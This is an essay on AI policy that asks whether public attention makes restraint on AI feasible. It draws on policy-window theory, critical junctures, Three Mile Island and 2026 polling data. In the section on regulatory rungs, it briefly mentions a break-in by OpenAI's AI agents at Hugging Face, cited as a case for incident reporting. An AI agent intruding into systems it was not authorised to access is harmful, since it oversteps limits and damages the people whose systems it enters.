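# Pivotal moments in AI policy: does a surge of public attention make restraint politically feasible?

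## The claim and the terms it uses

In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), a pivotal moment is a short period in which a surge of public attention lets governments pass limits on the technology that they had previously refused. Many people believe that 2026 is such a moment. Others doubt that attention can do this, or think that it produces bad law when it does. Campaigners earlier applied the same reasoning to medicines and nuclear power, usually soon after something had gone badly wrong. Someone who thinks the moment has come will use money and political favours now to push for the strictest rule available, while a doubter will save them or ask for less.

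People who announce such a moment mean different things by it. Writing for OpenAI in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) endorsed several bills that the company had not supported before. He urged haste because AI capabilities might soon outrun the institutions that govern them. *The bottleneck is political will not research*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, credits the release of a single AI model with opening "a brief window of attention". McGuire, in *The Coming AI Backlash*, thinks the window is open for nearly the opposite reason. He expects AI to dominate the American presidential election of 2028, and he wants good rules in place before public anger produces hasty ones.

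### The argument

The version in which attention does the work has four premises:

1. Salience has risen. AI weighs more with people, against all other issues, than it used to.
2. Officeholders, when someone presses them, take up options they had refused, and they get those options past the veto points before attention falls.
3. What they adopt is restraint, as opposed to a milder rule.
4. The restraint stays in force once attention has moved elsewhere.

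Therefore restraint is feasible now.

Each premise depends on the ones before it, so the whole argument is less likely to hold than any single step. Someone who gives each premise a 70% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, should give all four together about a 24% chance (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). A false premise would defeat only this argument for restraint, since a government might still adopt a strict limit in a deal that few voters noticed.

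Salience is how much an issue matters to people relative to other issues, as distinct from what they think about it. People can easily dislike AI without considering it an important issue. McGuire cites figures in which 26 percent of American voters have positive feelings about AI and 46 percent have negative ones, and in which only 10 percent of Americans are more excited than concerned. Yet when he wrote, AI did not appear on Gallup's list of the issues that voters consider most important. A poll that finds AI unpopular is therefore not evidence for the first premise. Because salience is relative, it can also fall while worry about AI holds steady, for example if prices jump or a war begins.

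The step from salience to policy is also open to dispute. According to Leicht's *Seductive Salience*, AI policy advocates generally believe that rising salience draws policymakers' interest, and that policymakers then decide according to what the public thinks. Leicht thinks this is wrong. He expects that once AI becomes a leading issue, its politics will follow the economy and the general mood more closely than the merits of any proposal, so attention will make outcomes more volatile but not reliably better. If he is right, officeholders might respond to rising attention without adopting useful restraint.

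### Why limits usually fail

A new limit on a technology starts at a disadvantage that has little to do with its merits, partly because of veto points, the stages at which one person or body can block a measure. A bill's supporters have to win at every veto point, while its opponents have to win at only one. California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on the safety of advanced AI models, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) quotes his demand for an approach "based on empirical evidence and science". The president has the same power over federal bills, and *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (Common Dreams, 2026) reports what Donald Trump told the United Nations about advanced AI that September: "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

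Restraint also brings concentrated losses and diffuse benefits. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article, observes that the gains from an innovation tend to be concrete, immediate and private, while its harms tend to be delayed, spread out and collective. A company that would lose a product launch knows what it stands to lose and can pay lobbyists, whereas someone whom a rule spares from an accident never finds out. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) argues that when the public does not weigh an issue heavily, elites and institutions settle it. For AI in the United States, those currently include a strong technology lobby and several new political funds that back candidates disinclined to regulate it. In Europe, according to the Effective Altruism Forum essay, industry had seven times as many meetings on AI with the European Commission in 2023 as civil society did.

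Time is also limited. A legislature can deal with only a few large matters in a session, so a bill can die without anyone voting against it. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* mentions that in September 2026 ten members of the House of Representatives, from both parties, urged their leaders to speed up pending AI oversight bills. Those bills already had texts and sponsors but were not high on the legislative agenda.

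Attention could weaken all of these obstacles. Voters who care a lot about an issue can punish a legislator for ignoring it, so legislators have more reason to act even when the benefit is diffuse. Leaders find floor time for issues in the news. A veto does a governor more political damage when the public is watching. But attention also mobilises opponents, who still need to win only once. Consistent with this, Leicht is sceptical of salience as a tool for writing laws but thinks it works very well for stopping things.

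### The Collingridge dilemma

The usual reason for advocates to act during one surge of attention, rather than wait for the next, is that a technology is easy to change before its harms are known and hard to change afterwards. This is called the Collingridge dilemma, after David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy who set it out in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*.

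Early on, a technology is still taking shape and few people depend on it, so a government could redirect it easily. But its effects only show once people have built it into products and used it at scale, so nobody can yet say with confidence what to change. By the time the effects are plain, companies have invested, workers have trained, and customers have arranged their lives around the product, so all of them have reasons to resist. Edge's *What Is Your Favorite Deep, Elegant, or Beautiful Explanation?* (2012) quotes Collingridge's description of change at this later stage as "expensive, difficult and time consuming".

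A surge of attention looks like a partial escape, because an alarming event can reveal a danger while the technology is still fairly young and put the interests around it on the defensive for a while. But attention fades within months or years while the technology keeps gaining defenders, so the same amount of attention may achieve less the next time. This may already be happening with AI, which McGuire calls the driving force behind the American economy.

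The dilemma is too strong as a general law. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews about forty years of environmental and safety regulation and finds that governments often did catch up. For example, they let millions of dirty cars onto the road and then cleaned them up. Air pollution could be controlled because the physical and chemical processes behind it were familiar even when the machines were new. Nuclear power and civil aviation could be made safe because a small number of competent operators could build redundant safety into every plant and aircraft. The article finds control hardest where the mechanism of harm is newly identified, where the risk depends on how people respond to the technology, and where capabilities are "diffuse, expansive, and weakly defined". General-purpose AI seems to fit the last description fairly well. Catching up late also counts as success only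 if the damage in the meantime is reversible, and advocates of restraint on AI fear irreversible damage.

Governments can respond to the dilemma without restraining anything yet. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) proposes that they avoid overregulating in the short term and build up their capacity to regulate competently, in case it later becomes clear that they must. This deals with the shortage of knowledge but helps less with the political problem, because a government that has the staff and data to impose a limit in five years will still have to overcome opposition from whatever interests have developed by then.

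### Five rungs

"Regulating AI" covers measures so different that a surge of attention could deliver a great many of them without slowing anything. Five rungs, in rough order of severity, separate them:

1. **Disclosure and incident reporting.** Developers must publish information about their systems, or tell an authority when something goes wrong. The European Union's AI Act has an incident-reporting duty. Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, holds that it covered the break-in by OpenAI's AI agents at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, but that it may not cover future incidents.
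2. **Compulsory tests or audits.** Developers must examine their systems, or let outsiders do so. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*, a blog post on the politics of September 2026, describes a United States Senate bill that would make developers of frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) submit to federal assessments.
3. **Power to block a release.** An authority can refuse permission. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed this in September 2026: under their bill, advanced AI systems would need federal approval before deployment, as the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) reports.
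4. **A temporary pause or cap.** Building stops, or stays below a set size, until a date passes or a condition holds. McGuire mentions a call by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez for a national moratorium on building data centres until strong regulations are in place.
5. **A ban.** The prohibition has no end date. The Sanders–Casar bill would permanently prohibit artificial superintelligence, which it defines as AI that surpasses human cognitive performance in most domains or that could destroy or disempower humanity.

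Restraint is a rule or agreement that stops or delays the building or release of something its makers would otherwise go ahead with. Blocking powers, pauses and bans are all forms of restraint. Oversight rules require a developer to disclose, test, audit or report, but give nobody the power to stop development or release.

A doubtful case can be classified by what happens after a bad test result. The law is an oversight rule if the developer must publish the result but may then carry on, and it contains a blocking power, whatever its title, if the developer may not release the model. A single clause can make the difference. The rungs are only roughly ordered, since a six-month pause might well cost a company less than a licensing office that operates for decades.

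Voluntary arrangements fall below the lowest rung of the ladder. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order that set up a process for developers to share models with the government before release, but ExecutiveGov notes that taking part is voluntary. Britain's AI Security Institute also relies on developers to cooperate voluntarily, and Mondaq's *AI Regulation Under Pressure* reports that the AI company Anthropic decided not to submit its model Claude Mythos 5.1 to the institute for testing before release.

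Casper and colleagues similarly distinguish process regulation, which limits how developers do their work, from substantive regulation, which limits what they may do with their systems. They argue that scientific uncertainty can be a fair reason to postpone substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because process rules produce the missing evidence. If they are right, the best argument for the lower rungs does not support the higher ones, and a legislator can accept it in full and still vote against a pause.

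Companies' interests point the same way. *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?* argues that large laboratories can absorb the cost of audits and compliance departments more easily than small rivals can, which weakens the concentrated opposition a new rule would ordinarily meet. Lehane's endorsements are consistent with this. Two of the California bills he supports concern AI auditors and assessors, and as he describes them, neither lets anyone halt a model. He also calls for shared standards on when development should slow or stop, but doesn't name a body that could order it. So evidence that officeholders have acted, even quickly and over objections, can't settle the third premise until someone checks which rung they reached.

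### What "feasible" means

Political feasibility is the probability that a measure becomes law if capable people seriously try to enact it. Philosophers make feasibility conditional on an attempt because an action can be feasible even when nobody is likely to try it. Southwood's *The feasibility issue* gives the example of Australia, which is virtually certain not to invade Tuvalu but could easily do so. *Political Feasibility* (Gilabert and Lawford-Smith, 2012) offers two tests, which Hamlin (2017) quotes in full in *Feasibility Four Ways*. Under the yes-or-no test, an outcome is feasible for an agent only if no hard constraint, such as a law of logic or nature, rules it out. Under the comparative test, one outcome is more feasible than another if it is more probable, given that the agent tries and given the soft constraints, which are economic, institutional and cultural facts that make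 success harder but not impossible.

Lawford-Smith, in *Understanding Political Feasibility*, turns the comparative test into a formula:

SF(O) = P(O | maxA)

The feasibility of an outcome is its probability if the agent takes the best action open to them. This definition excludes the agent's own unwillingness, because otherwise people could escape any obligation by being unwilling to meet it. It includes other people's unwillingness, which is part of the situation the agent faces.

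Whether a bill is feasible then depends largely on who counts as the agent. Almost any bill is feasible for Congress and the president acting together, since they need only want it, while almost none is feasible for one senator without allies. For the claim about pivotal moments, the sensible choice of agent is a coalition of sponsors and advocates that could realistically form, so reluctance among committee chairs, party leaders and the president makes a bill less feasible.

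Treating the coalition as the agent also weakens a standard objection. Southwood describes a champion swimmer whose phobia of jellyfish makes him unable even to try to save someone from drowning. The conditional account implies that the rescue is feasible for him, which sounds wrong to many people. The political counterpart might be a party leader who cannot bring himself to defy his donors, but his inability is then just one of the obstacles the coalition faces. Southwood raises a related worry that is harder to answer. Loose groups may not be agents at all, so it is unclear what it would mean for them to try. Leicht observes that the people who want AI regulated agree much less about what to ask for than their shared rhetoric suggests, and if they cannot settle on a bill, they have arguably not yet tried to secure restraint.

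A judgement of feasibility also needs a date and a duration. The Los Angeles Times considers the Sanders–Casar bill unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress. Because the bill's sponsors are already trying to pass it, that is close to a judgement of feasibility, but only for this Congress. Casar and Sanders present the bill as a priority for Democrats if they win both chambers. Lawford-Smith treats stability as part of feasibility, so the question is always whether an outcome can last for a given length of time, which is why the argument needs its fourth premise.

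A bill can be popular and fairly feasible but unlikely to pass at present. In an invented example, a state bill would let a safety office block the release of an AI model. Seventy percent of voters approve of it, though few would change their vote over it. A committee, two chambers and the governor can each veto it. If well-organised sponsors pushed the bill, it would have a 0.8 probability of clearing each veto point it reached, so its feasibility is 0.8⁴, or about 41 percent. But the likely sponsors are busy with housing, and the chance that they make a serious attempt this year is one in ten. Without an attempt the bill dies, so its present likelihood is 0.1 × 0.41, or about 4 percent.

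An AI accident that fills the news could change these numbers in several ways. If more sponsors come forward and the chance of a serious attempt rises to 60 percent, the bill's likelihood rises to about 25 percent, but its feasibility stays at 41 percent because nothing has changed at the veto points. If officials instead become more willing to pass the bill, so that each veto point passes it with probability 0.9, feasibility rises to about 66 percent. If instead the governor turns against the bill and his probability drops from 0.8 to 0.1, feasibility falls to 5 percent, even though 70 percent of voters still support it. Many new bills after a shock are evidence that more people are trying. To find out whether restraint has become more feasible, one has to look at what happened to the bills that capable sponsors pushed as far as a committee chair, a floor vote or a governor's desk.

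## Policy windows, focusing events, critical junctures and warning shots

Political scientists were studying sudden openings for policy change decades before anyone applied the idea to AI, and they use several related terms. A policy window is a period when a proposal has a chance of being adopted. A focusing event is an event that may open such a window, and a critical juncture is a period when choices have unusually lasting effects. People who think AI has reached a pivotal moment sometimes claim one of these but offer evidence for another.

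### How a proposal gets its chance

The standard account comes from the American political scientist John Kingdon, whose 1984 book *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* drew on interviews with people who worked on health and transport policy in Washington. Kingdon argued that officials suddenly take up a subject they have ignored for years when three largely independent processes, which he called streams, meet. *Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) explains the model and applies it to American AI policy.

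In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as a problem for government to address. A disaster, a bad statistic or complaints about an existing programme can prompt this. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, often with no particular crisis in mind. Kingdon thought most ideas fail at this stage and the rest go through "softening", in which specialists reshape an idea until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to approve it. The politics stream consists of the public mood, pressure from interest groups, and who holds office.

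A window opens when something changes in the problem or politics stream and officials become willing to listen. A policy entrepreneur then has to bring the three streams together, which Kingdon called coupling, by persuading officials that a particular proposal addresses the problem on their minds and that now is a good time to back it. Entrepreneurs have usually had the proposal for years and been waiting for a problem to attach it to. So if Kingdon is right, what a government adopts after a shock depends heavily on what specialists had ready. If they have prepared audit rules and nobody has drafted a workable licensing law, the government will probably adopt audit rules.

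Schiff's evidence shows that the streams can be far apart. He coded 63 strategic documents on AI that the American federal government published or collected between 2016 and 2020. They often mentioned ethics, but the events and statistics they cited were mostly about economic and geopolitical competition, and their ethical concerns seldom became specific proposals. He suggests that privacy got further than inequality because it seemed to have technical fixes, whereas people disagreed about the values involved in reducing inequality. These documents predate ChatGPT and don't show what officials would have done under public pressure, but they suggest that officials can accept that a problem exists while having very few proposals ready to deal with it.

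Kingdon mainly explained how subjects reach the agenda. In AI debates, people usually use "policy window" in a stronger sense, to mean a short period in which a proposal that previously had no chance can be enacted. But a bill can reach the agenda and still fail at the next veto point.

Kingdon also used "focusing event" loosely, for a crisis or disaster, a powerful symbol, or a policymaker's personal experience. Thomas Birkland, a political scientist who studies disasters, defined the term more narrowly in *After Disaster* (1997). In his definition, a potential focusing event is sudden and relatively rare. It does harm, or reveals that greater harm is possible, and the harm falls on an identifiable place or community. Policymakers and the public learn of it at virtually the same time.

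The last criterion matters because officials and companies who hear about an accident first can prepare an explanation before anyone asks for one. An AI company that discloses an incident months later, together with the fix, removes much of its political force. Harm that builds up gradually, such as the loss of jobs in one occupation, does not meet the suddenness criterion, however large it becomes.

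Birkland called such events "potential" because many of them change nothing. In his book, he compared earthquakes, hurricanes, oil spills and nuclear accidents and found that they produce different kinds of politics. After the oil tanker Exxon Valdez did highly visible damage in Alaska in 1989, Congress ended a fourteen-year deadlock over oil-spill legislation. Birkland (2018) argues that Kingdon's original idea was too broad, and that researchers have mostly kept only the part about unpredictable events that push everything else off the agenda.

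### How attention rises and falls

Kingdon and Birkland explain how an opening begins. Downs (1972), in *Up and Down with Ecology*, was more interested in why it ends. He argued that public attention to most domestic problems in the United States passes through five stages:

1. **Pre-problem.** Conditions are bad and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. Conditions are often worse at this stage than when the public does notice.
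2. **Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.** People become frightened, often after dramatic events, and also confident that society can solve the problem quickly.
3. **Realising the cost.** They learn that a real solution would be expensive, and that the problem comes partly from arrangements that benefit millions of people.
4. **Gradual decline.** Some people get discouraged, some find the subject threatening and avoid it, and others get bored. Another issue is usually entering its second stage by then.
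5. **Post-problem.** Attention stays low, with occasional revivals, but the programmes and agencies that the government created earlier mostly survive.

Downs thought only some problems go through the issue-attention cycle. These problems tend to hurt a minority, usually under 15 percent of the population, and to arise from arrangements that benefit a majority or a powerful minority. They also lack, or have lost, anything intrinsically exciting. Riots held attention while television showed them every night, and interest in their causes fell sharply once the coverage stopped.

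If Downs is right, advocates of restraint have to act during the second stage, before most people have thought about the cost. But as *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (Peters and Hogwood, 1985) points out, he left it unclear whether governments act before or after the third stage. The order makes a large difference, because if people discover the cost only after a law has passed, there is already an agency with staff and clients who will defend it.

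Peters and Hogwood tested the issue-attention cycle against changes in the organisation of the American federal government. They recorded 2,071 occasions between March 1933 and July 1982 when it created, replaced or abolished an organisation. Almost every policy area had a clear peak decade, which differed between areas. Organisational activity peaked during or just after the peak in public concern. In five areas where they could compare activity before and after the peak decade, it was on average 66 percent higher afterwards.

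This gives only rough support to Downs's claim that public attention has lasting effects, because replacing or closing an agency also counts as activity, and an agency can survive while its policy changes. Downs cited the Office of Economic Opportunity, set up for President Lyndon Johnson's War on Poverty, as a body that still existed after public attention had moved on. But a smaller agency replaced it in 1975, and that one closed in 1981, although some of its programmes continued elsewhere.

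According to Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026), Kingdon's model has difficulty explaining why most policies hardly change when so many things can disturb them. In their 1993 book *Agendas and Instability in American Politics*, Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones explain this stability by policy monopolies, in which a small set of agencies, legislators and interest groups controls both how people understand an issue and which institutions decide it. For example, as long as nuclear power was understood as a technical matter of cheap electricity, few outsiders had a reason or a place to object.

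Inside a policy monopoly, negative feedback dominates, so a challenge provokes a response that restores the old policy. Positive feedback begins when people start to see the issue differently and other committees, courts and state governments take an interest. Each gives critics another place to be heard, which attracts more critics. Baumgartner and Jones, in *Positive and Negative Feedback in Politics*, trace stability and upheaval to these two processes. The result is punctuated equilibrium, a term they borrowed from evolutionary biology, in which long periods of very small changes alternate with short bursts of very large ones.

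The theory predicts more large changes and fewer moderate ones than a steady process would produce. It does not predict when a burst of change will come or its direction. A wave of enthusiasm for a new technology can create a monopoly that protects the industry for decades, so a surge of attention to AI might produce subsidies as easily as restraint.

### When choices have lasting effects

The amount of change in a period doesn't determine how long its effects last. Historical institutionalists, who study how past decisions constrain later ones, use "critical juncture" for the periods that matter most in the long run. In *The Study of Critical Junctures* (2007), Capoccia and Kelemen criticized scholars for using the term casually, and defined it as a relatively short period in which people's choices are much more likely to affect the outcome of interest than they are before or after. "Short"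 is relative to how long the effects last, so a decade can be a critical juncture for an outcome a century later but not for one the next year.

On this definition, a juncture doesn't have to produce change. If powerful people could have chosen differently and seriously considered it, but kept the old arrangement, the period was still critical. Scholars who ignore such near misses will study only the crises that ended in reform, and will probably overestimate what crises do. A juncture is also specific to particular institutions. A crisis may leave a country's party system open to change while its courts carry on as before.

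Capoccia and Kelemen measure how critical a juncture was by two things. The probability jump is how much more likely the outcome became, with extra weight if it ended up nearly certain. Temporal leverage is how long the effects lasted relative to the juncture. They suggest combining them like this:

score = (P₁ − P₀) / (1 − ln P₁) × ln(T₁ / T₀)

P₀ is the lowest probability of the outcome just before or during the juncture, and P₁ is its probability afterwards. T₀ is the length of the juncture, and T₁ is the time from its end to the outcome. Taking the logarithm of the time ratio keeps events from scoring highest merely because they are old.

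Suppose the outcome of interest is that a licensing law for some dangerous technology is in force ten years from now, and a six-month crisis raises its probability from 0.1 to 0.6. Dividing the increase of 0.5 by 1 − ln 0.6, or about 1.51, gives 0.33. The effects last twenty times as long as the crisis, so multiplying by ln 20, or about 3.0, gives a score of 0.99. The second and third rows of this invented example each change one number from the first, and the last row is for the opposite outcome, no such law, with its own probabilities.

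| Invented case | P₀ | P₁ | T₀ | T₁ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law passes in a short crisis | 0.10 | 0.60 | 6 months | 10 years | 0.99 |
| Same law after five years of bargaining | 0.10 | 0.60 | 5 years | 10 years | 0.23 |
| Law passes, but its repeal is likely | 0.10 | 0.15 | 6 months | 10 years | 0.05 |
| Bill narrowly fails; the outcome is having no such law | 0.40 | 0.95 | 6 months | 10 years | 1.57 |

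The failed bill scores highest. Before the crisis, the likely outcome was no law. That outcome became less likely than not while the bill was close to passing, then almost certain once legislators rejected it. An attempt that narrowly fails can therefore matter more than one that succeeds but will probably be undone. These results depend on guessed probabilities, and Capoccia and Kelemen don't want historians to calculate scores. They offer the formula to clarify what people disagree about when they argue over which moment was decisive.

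Their two European examples show that publicity can be a poor guide to an event's importance. The 1958 Treaty of Rome let national courts refer questions of European law to the European Court of Justice. A low-level German customs official had suggested the provision, and the governments that signed the treaty did not foresee its effect. The provision gave the court a steady flow of cases and allies among national judges, which helped turn a set of treaties into something like a constitution. The court's rulings of 1963 and 1964 are far better known, but Capoccia and Kelemen rate them much lower as critical junctures, because the court had constant reason and opportunity to make such rulings and might well have made them later.

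### Warning shots and risk awareness moments

People who worry about extreme risks from AI have added the term "warning shot" for an event short of catastrophe that makes a larger future danger credible. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses a narrower definition that requires an AI system to cause a major accident. Others would also count a discovery that reveals a danger, or a demonstration of what a system can do, before anyone has been hurt.

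The difference affects how often to expect warning shots and how much force they will have. A worrying laboratory result meets the broad definition because of what it is evidence for, but it may well fail Birkland's criteria for a focusing event, which concern how people encounter it. The result harms no identifiable community, and specialists learn of it first. A fatal accident with an AI-controlled vehicle could easily be a focusing event without providing any evidence about more capable systems.

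In a blog post for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Oliver Guest proposed the term "risk awareness moment" for the point after which concern about extreme AI risks is high enough among the relevant people that extreme measures become possible, though not inevitable. The concern could come from an accident, a book or a gradual change of opinion. Who counts as relevant depends on the measure. An agreement between AI laboratories might require concern only among their leaders, while national regulation requires it among people in government and perhaps voters.

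The definition avoids the assumption that only a disaster can change minds. But because it defines a risk awareness moment as the point at which extreme measures become possible, nobody can test whether such moments make those measures possible. It is still an open question whether one has happened, and for which groups. Guest also thinks that some groups may never have one, for instance if AI advances too fast for the public to change its mind.

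He gives three reasons why even a well-informed and worried government might fail to act. The measures may be too hard to put in place quickly. People who come to see how dangerous AI could be may also see how beneficial it could be, and decide to take the risk. And countries may be unable to trust each other to keep an agreement.

### Where the concepts come apart

A surge of public attention, a policy window and a critical juncture can each occur without the others, although the simplest version of the pivotal-moment argument depends on all three occurring together.

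Public attention often spikes without opening a policy window, so measuring attention alone would not show whether policy change is feasible. An issue can dominate conversation for a month, but no one has a usable proposal, or the governor will veto the proposal. *Agenda Setting and the Policy Process*, an encyclopedia article on focusing events, notes that such events have different effects at different times and in different policy domains.

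Policy windows can also open without a surge of public attention. Kingdon noted that some open on a schedule, as with elections. Congress had declined for years to provide public health insurance for older Americans, but the Democrats' large victory in 1964 changed the membership of Congress and its committees. Medicare became law the next year without a medical disaster to prompt it. Expiring laws can have a similar effect. Congress gave a major surveillance power an end date in 2008, so it had to decide whether to renew the power in 2012, 2018 and 2024, whether or not surveillance was in the news. Such a deadline helps reformers because the power lapses unless its defenders win enough votes to renew it.

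Finally, a policy window may turn out not to be a critical juncture. In 1988 Congress passed the Medicare Catastrophic Coverage Act, which expanded the programme and charged older people for the expansion. Many of them were furious when they learned the cost, and Congress repealed most of the act the following year. The window was real, because a substantial bill got past every veto point, but it changed little in the long run. The equivalent for AI restraint would be a pause that lasts only until companies next lobby against it.

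### Three Mile Island

The nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania is a good test because nearly all of these concepts seem to apply to it. On 28 March 1979, pumps supplying cooling water to one of the plant's two reactors stopped. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water, and about half of the core melted. Very little radiation escaped and nobody died at the time, but officials contradicted each other in public, and about 140,000 people left the area. *The China Syndrome*, a film about a near-meltdown and a cover-up, had opened twelve days earlier.

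President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission under John Kemeny, the president of Dartmouth College. Its report, in October 1979, criticised attitudes in the industry and at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors. The report led to major reforms at the NRC, which tightened its requirements for operator training and emergency planning and paid more attention to how people behave at the controls. The commission did not recommend an end to nuclear construction, and in November the House of Representatives voted down a proposed moratorium on new construction permits.

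Some restraint did follow, mostly through powers that the NRC already had. It issued no new operating licences for roughly a year, and kept the undamaged reactor at Three Mile Island shut until 1985. A new requirement for evacuation plans also turned out to be stricter than it looked, because it in effect gave state and local officials a veto. On Long Island, they refused to take part in planning for the Shoreham plant, which was completed but never operated commercially.

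American utilities acted too, founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979. They fund the institute, which sets standards, inspects plants and compares their performance, so that managers of a badly run plant face pressure from their peers. After the 1986 accident at Chernobyl, operators around the world used INPO as a model for an international association.

Three Mile Island drew a great deal of attention abroad, but it did not open a policy window for binding international rules, and no treaty followed. The State Department sent NRC reports to many governments, France and the Netherlands sent observers, and opponents of nuclear power demonstrated in Germany. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body concerned with nuclear energy, reviewed its safety standards, which remained voluntary, and in 1982 began sending inspection teams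 to countries that asked for them. No other country had suffered harm, and the United States could correct the failures by itself.

Reactor orders in the United States had already collapsed before the accident, so it can't have caused the collapse, though that is its most famous supposed effect. Utilities ordered around forty reactors in 1973 but only two in 1978, the year before the accident. Growth in electricity demand had slowed, while interest rates and construction costs had risen. After the accident, utilities cancelled many more planned reactors, and the NRC did not approve construction of another new plant until 2012. The accident probably made a recovery less likely and certainly made plants more expensive.

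Nuclear power is one of Baumgartner and Jones's main cases, and their account fits these dates better than one that begins with the Three Mile Island accident in March 1979. Critics had been gaining access to regulators, courts and Congress since the late 1960s. In 1974 Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission, which had both promoted and regulated nuclear power. The monopoly over nuclear policy had largely broken down before the accident, so the accident strengthened critics who already had access to policymakers.

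Writers disagree about how much the Three Mile Island accident changed. *Lessons from Three Mile Island for AI Warning Shots* treats it as a case in which the public successfully demanded legislation to reduce future risks. Birkland finds that it had less concrete results than the Exxon Valdez spill, because its effects were intangible. Walker, in his history *Three Mile Island*, calls it the most important event in the first fifty years of American nuclear regulation. These judgements are easier to reconcile if one asks, as Capoccia and Kelemen would, which outcomes the accident was critical for. It seems to have been a critical juncture for how American utilities train operators and inspect each other. The probability jump was small for new reactor orders, which were already close to zero, and there was hardly any for international law.

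Three Mile Island therefore gives only partial support to the pivotal-moment argument. Attention rose quickly and officials took new steps. But most of the lasting changes were oversight rules and self-regulation, and the clearest new restraint came from an agency that could already stop a plant without a new law. The United States had no comparable licensing agency for AI in 2026, so officials would have fewer existing powers to use after a similar shock.

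### Recognising a window beforehand

The main objection to these ideas is that people can identify a policy window only afterwards. If a bill passes, they conclude that the window was open, and if it fails, that the window was closed or the policy entrepreneurs were clumsy. Because the idea fits every result, it can't predict any of them or help someone decide whether to spend political capital this month. Loose use of the term makes the problem worse. Schiff, writing several years after the first documents in his sample, judged that the window for American AI policy was "not yet closed", but a window that stays open for years is hard to distinguish from ordinary politics.

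Several of the conditions can be observed in advance. These include whether a proposal exists as a legal text, with a sponsor and a cost estimate. The schedule is also known for elections, expiring laws and the annual bills to which legislators can attach an amendment. It is often public knowledge which committee chairs and executives have promised to block a measure, and whether any of them is about to leave. Nobody can predict when an accident will happen, but it is possible to say beforehand which measures one would probably make politically feasible.

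In practice this means writing down the forecast before the vote. Capoccia and Kelemen's treatment of near misses helps with scoring the forecast, because a narrow defeat after serious consideration is evidence of an opening, while a bill that never gets a hearing is evidence against one. Someone who had gone through the checklist in April 1979 might have predicted better training and emergency planning, since specialists could supply both and the NRC could impose them on its own. They would have had more doubts about a moratorium, which had to pass a Congress worried about oil supplies.

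That is a forecast made with the outcome known, so it deserves little weight. A single case also can't show how often the checklist's conditions are met and no law passes. Every year there are proposals with texts and sponsors, elections come regularly, and most bills still fail. Ready proposals and approaching deadlines may be nearly necessary for a window but far from sufficient. To find out how much a surge of attention adds, one would have to compare how well-prepared proposals fare during surges and in quiet years.

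## How far attention to AI has risen

In the summer of 2026, 1 or 2 percent of Americans named AI when pollsters asked them for the single most important issue. In November, 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centres had been a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Most of the gap between these figures probably comes from how different the two questions were, rather than from a rise in public attention.

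### What each instrument measures

Open questions are the strictest test of attention to AI, because respondents have to think of it unprompted and choose it over every other issue. In *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center*, Daniller, Cerda and colleagues (2026) asked 1,793 American adults on 6–12 July which one issue they would most like congressional candidates in their district to talk about. Two percent named technology or AI, 27 percent named an economic issue, and another 27 percent had no answer. Open questions can miss concern about AI, since someone who expects AI to take her job may well answer "jobs". Published results also tend to omit uncommon answers. The chart in Pew Research Center's *Economic issues are top of mind for voters in the midterms* (2026) shows only answers that reached 4 percent, so AI does not appear in it.

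When respondents choose from a list, the results depend partly on which issues it includes. Daniller and colleagues gave the other half of their sample five issues and an "other" box. Healthcare got 19 percent, compared with 4 percent in the open version, and the economy got 47 percent, compared with 27. AI was not on the list, and too few people wrote it in to form a category. Echelon Insights' *June 2026 Omnibus Topline* (2026) included AI among sixteen issues. Of 1,012 likely voters interviewed on 11–14 June, 1 percent chose AI as the biggest issue facing the country and 3 percent chose it as the second biggest, while 29 percent put the cost of living first. One percent of that sample is about ten people, so a rise to 2 percent in the next poll of the same size could easily have been chance.

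Prompted questions about AI alone produce much larger numbers. AP-NORC (2026) polled 2,140 adults on 24–28 September, and 64 percent thought AI had been developing "too fast", according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026). Respondents to such a question don't weigh AI against other issues, so it measures opinion rather than salience. A Marquette poll of Wisconsin voters measured both. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* reports that these voters strongly opposed data centres but ranked them below the cost of living, immigration and the economy.

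Surveys of legislative staff get closer to the people who make decisions. In April, Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* asked senior congressional staff which three issues would matter most to Americans in the midterms. Six percent included AI or data centres (7 percent of Democrats and 5 percent of Republicans), while 93 percent included inflation. Punchbowl gives no sample size, and the question measures what staff believe voters care about, not how worried the staff are themselves. Those beliefs still matter, because a legislator who thinks voters are indifferent to AI has little reason to spend floor time on a bill about it.

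News counts and search data are available daily and go back years, so they are useful for dating a change in public attention. They are less useful for judging its size, because many articles about AI concern share prices or new products, and many people who search for "ChatGPT" just want to use it.

### Why 1 percent and 56 percent can both be right

The 56 percent comes from the November exit poll, in which 23 percent of voters called data centres "crucial" to their vote for Congress and 33 percent called them a "major" factor (Nazzaro and Frazin, *Voters fiercely reject data centers*).

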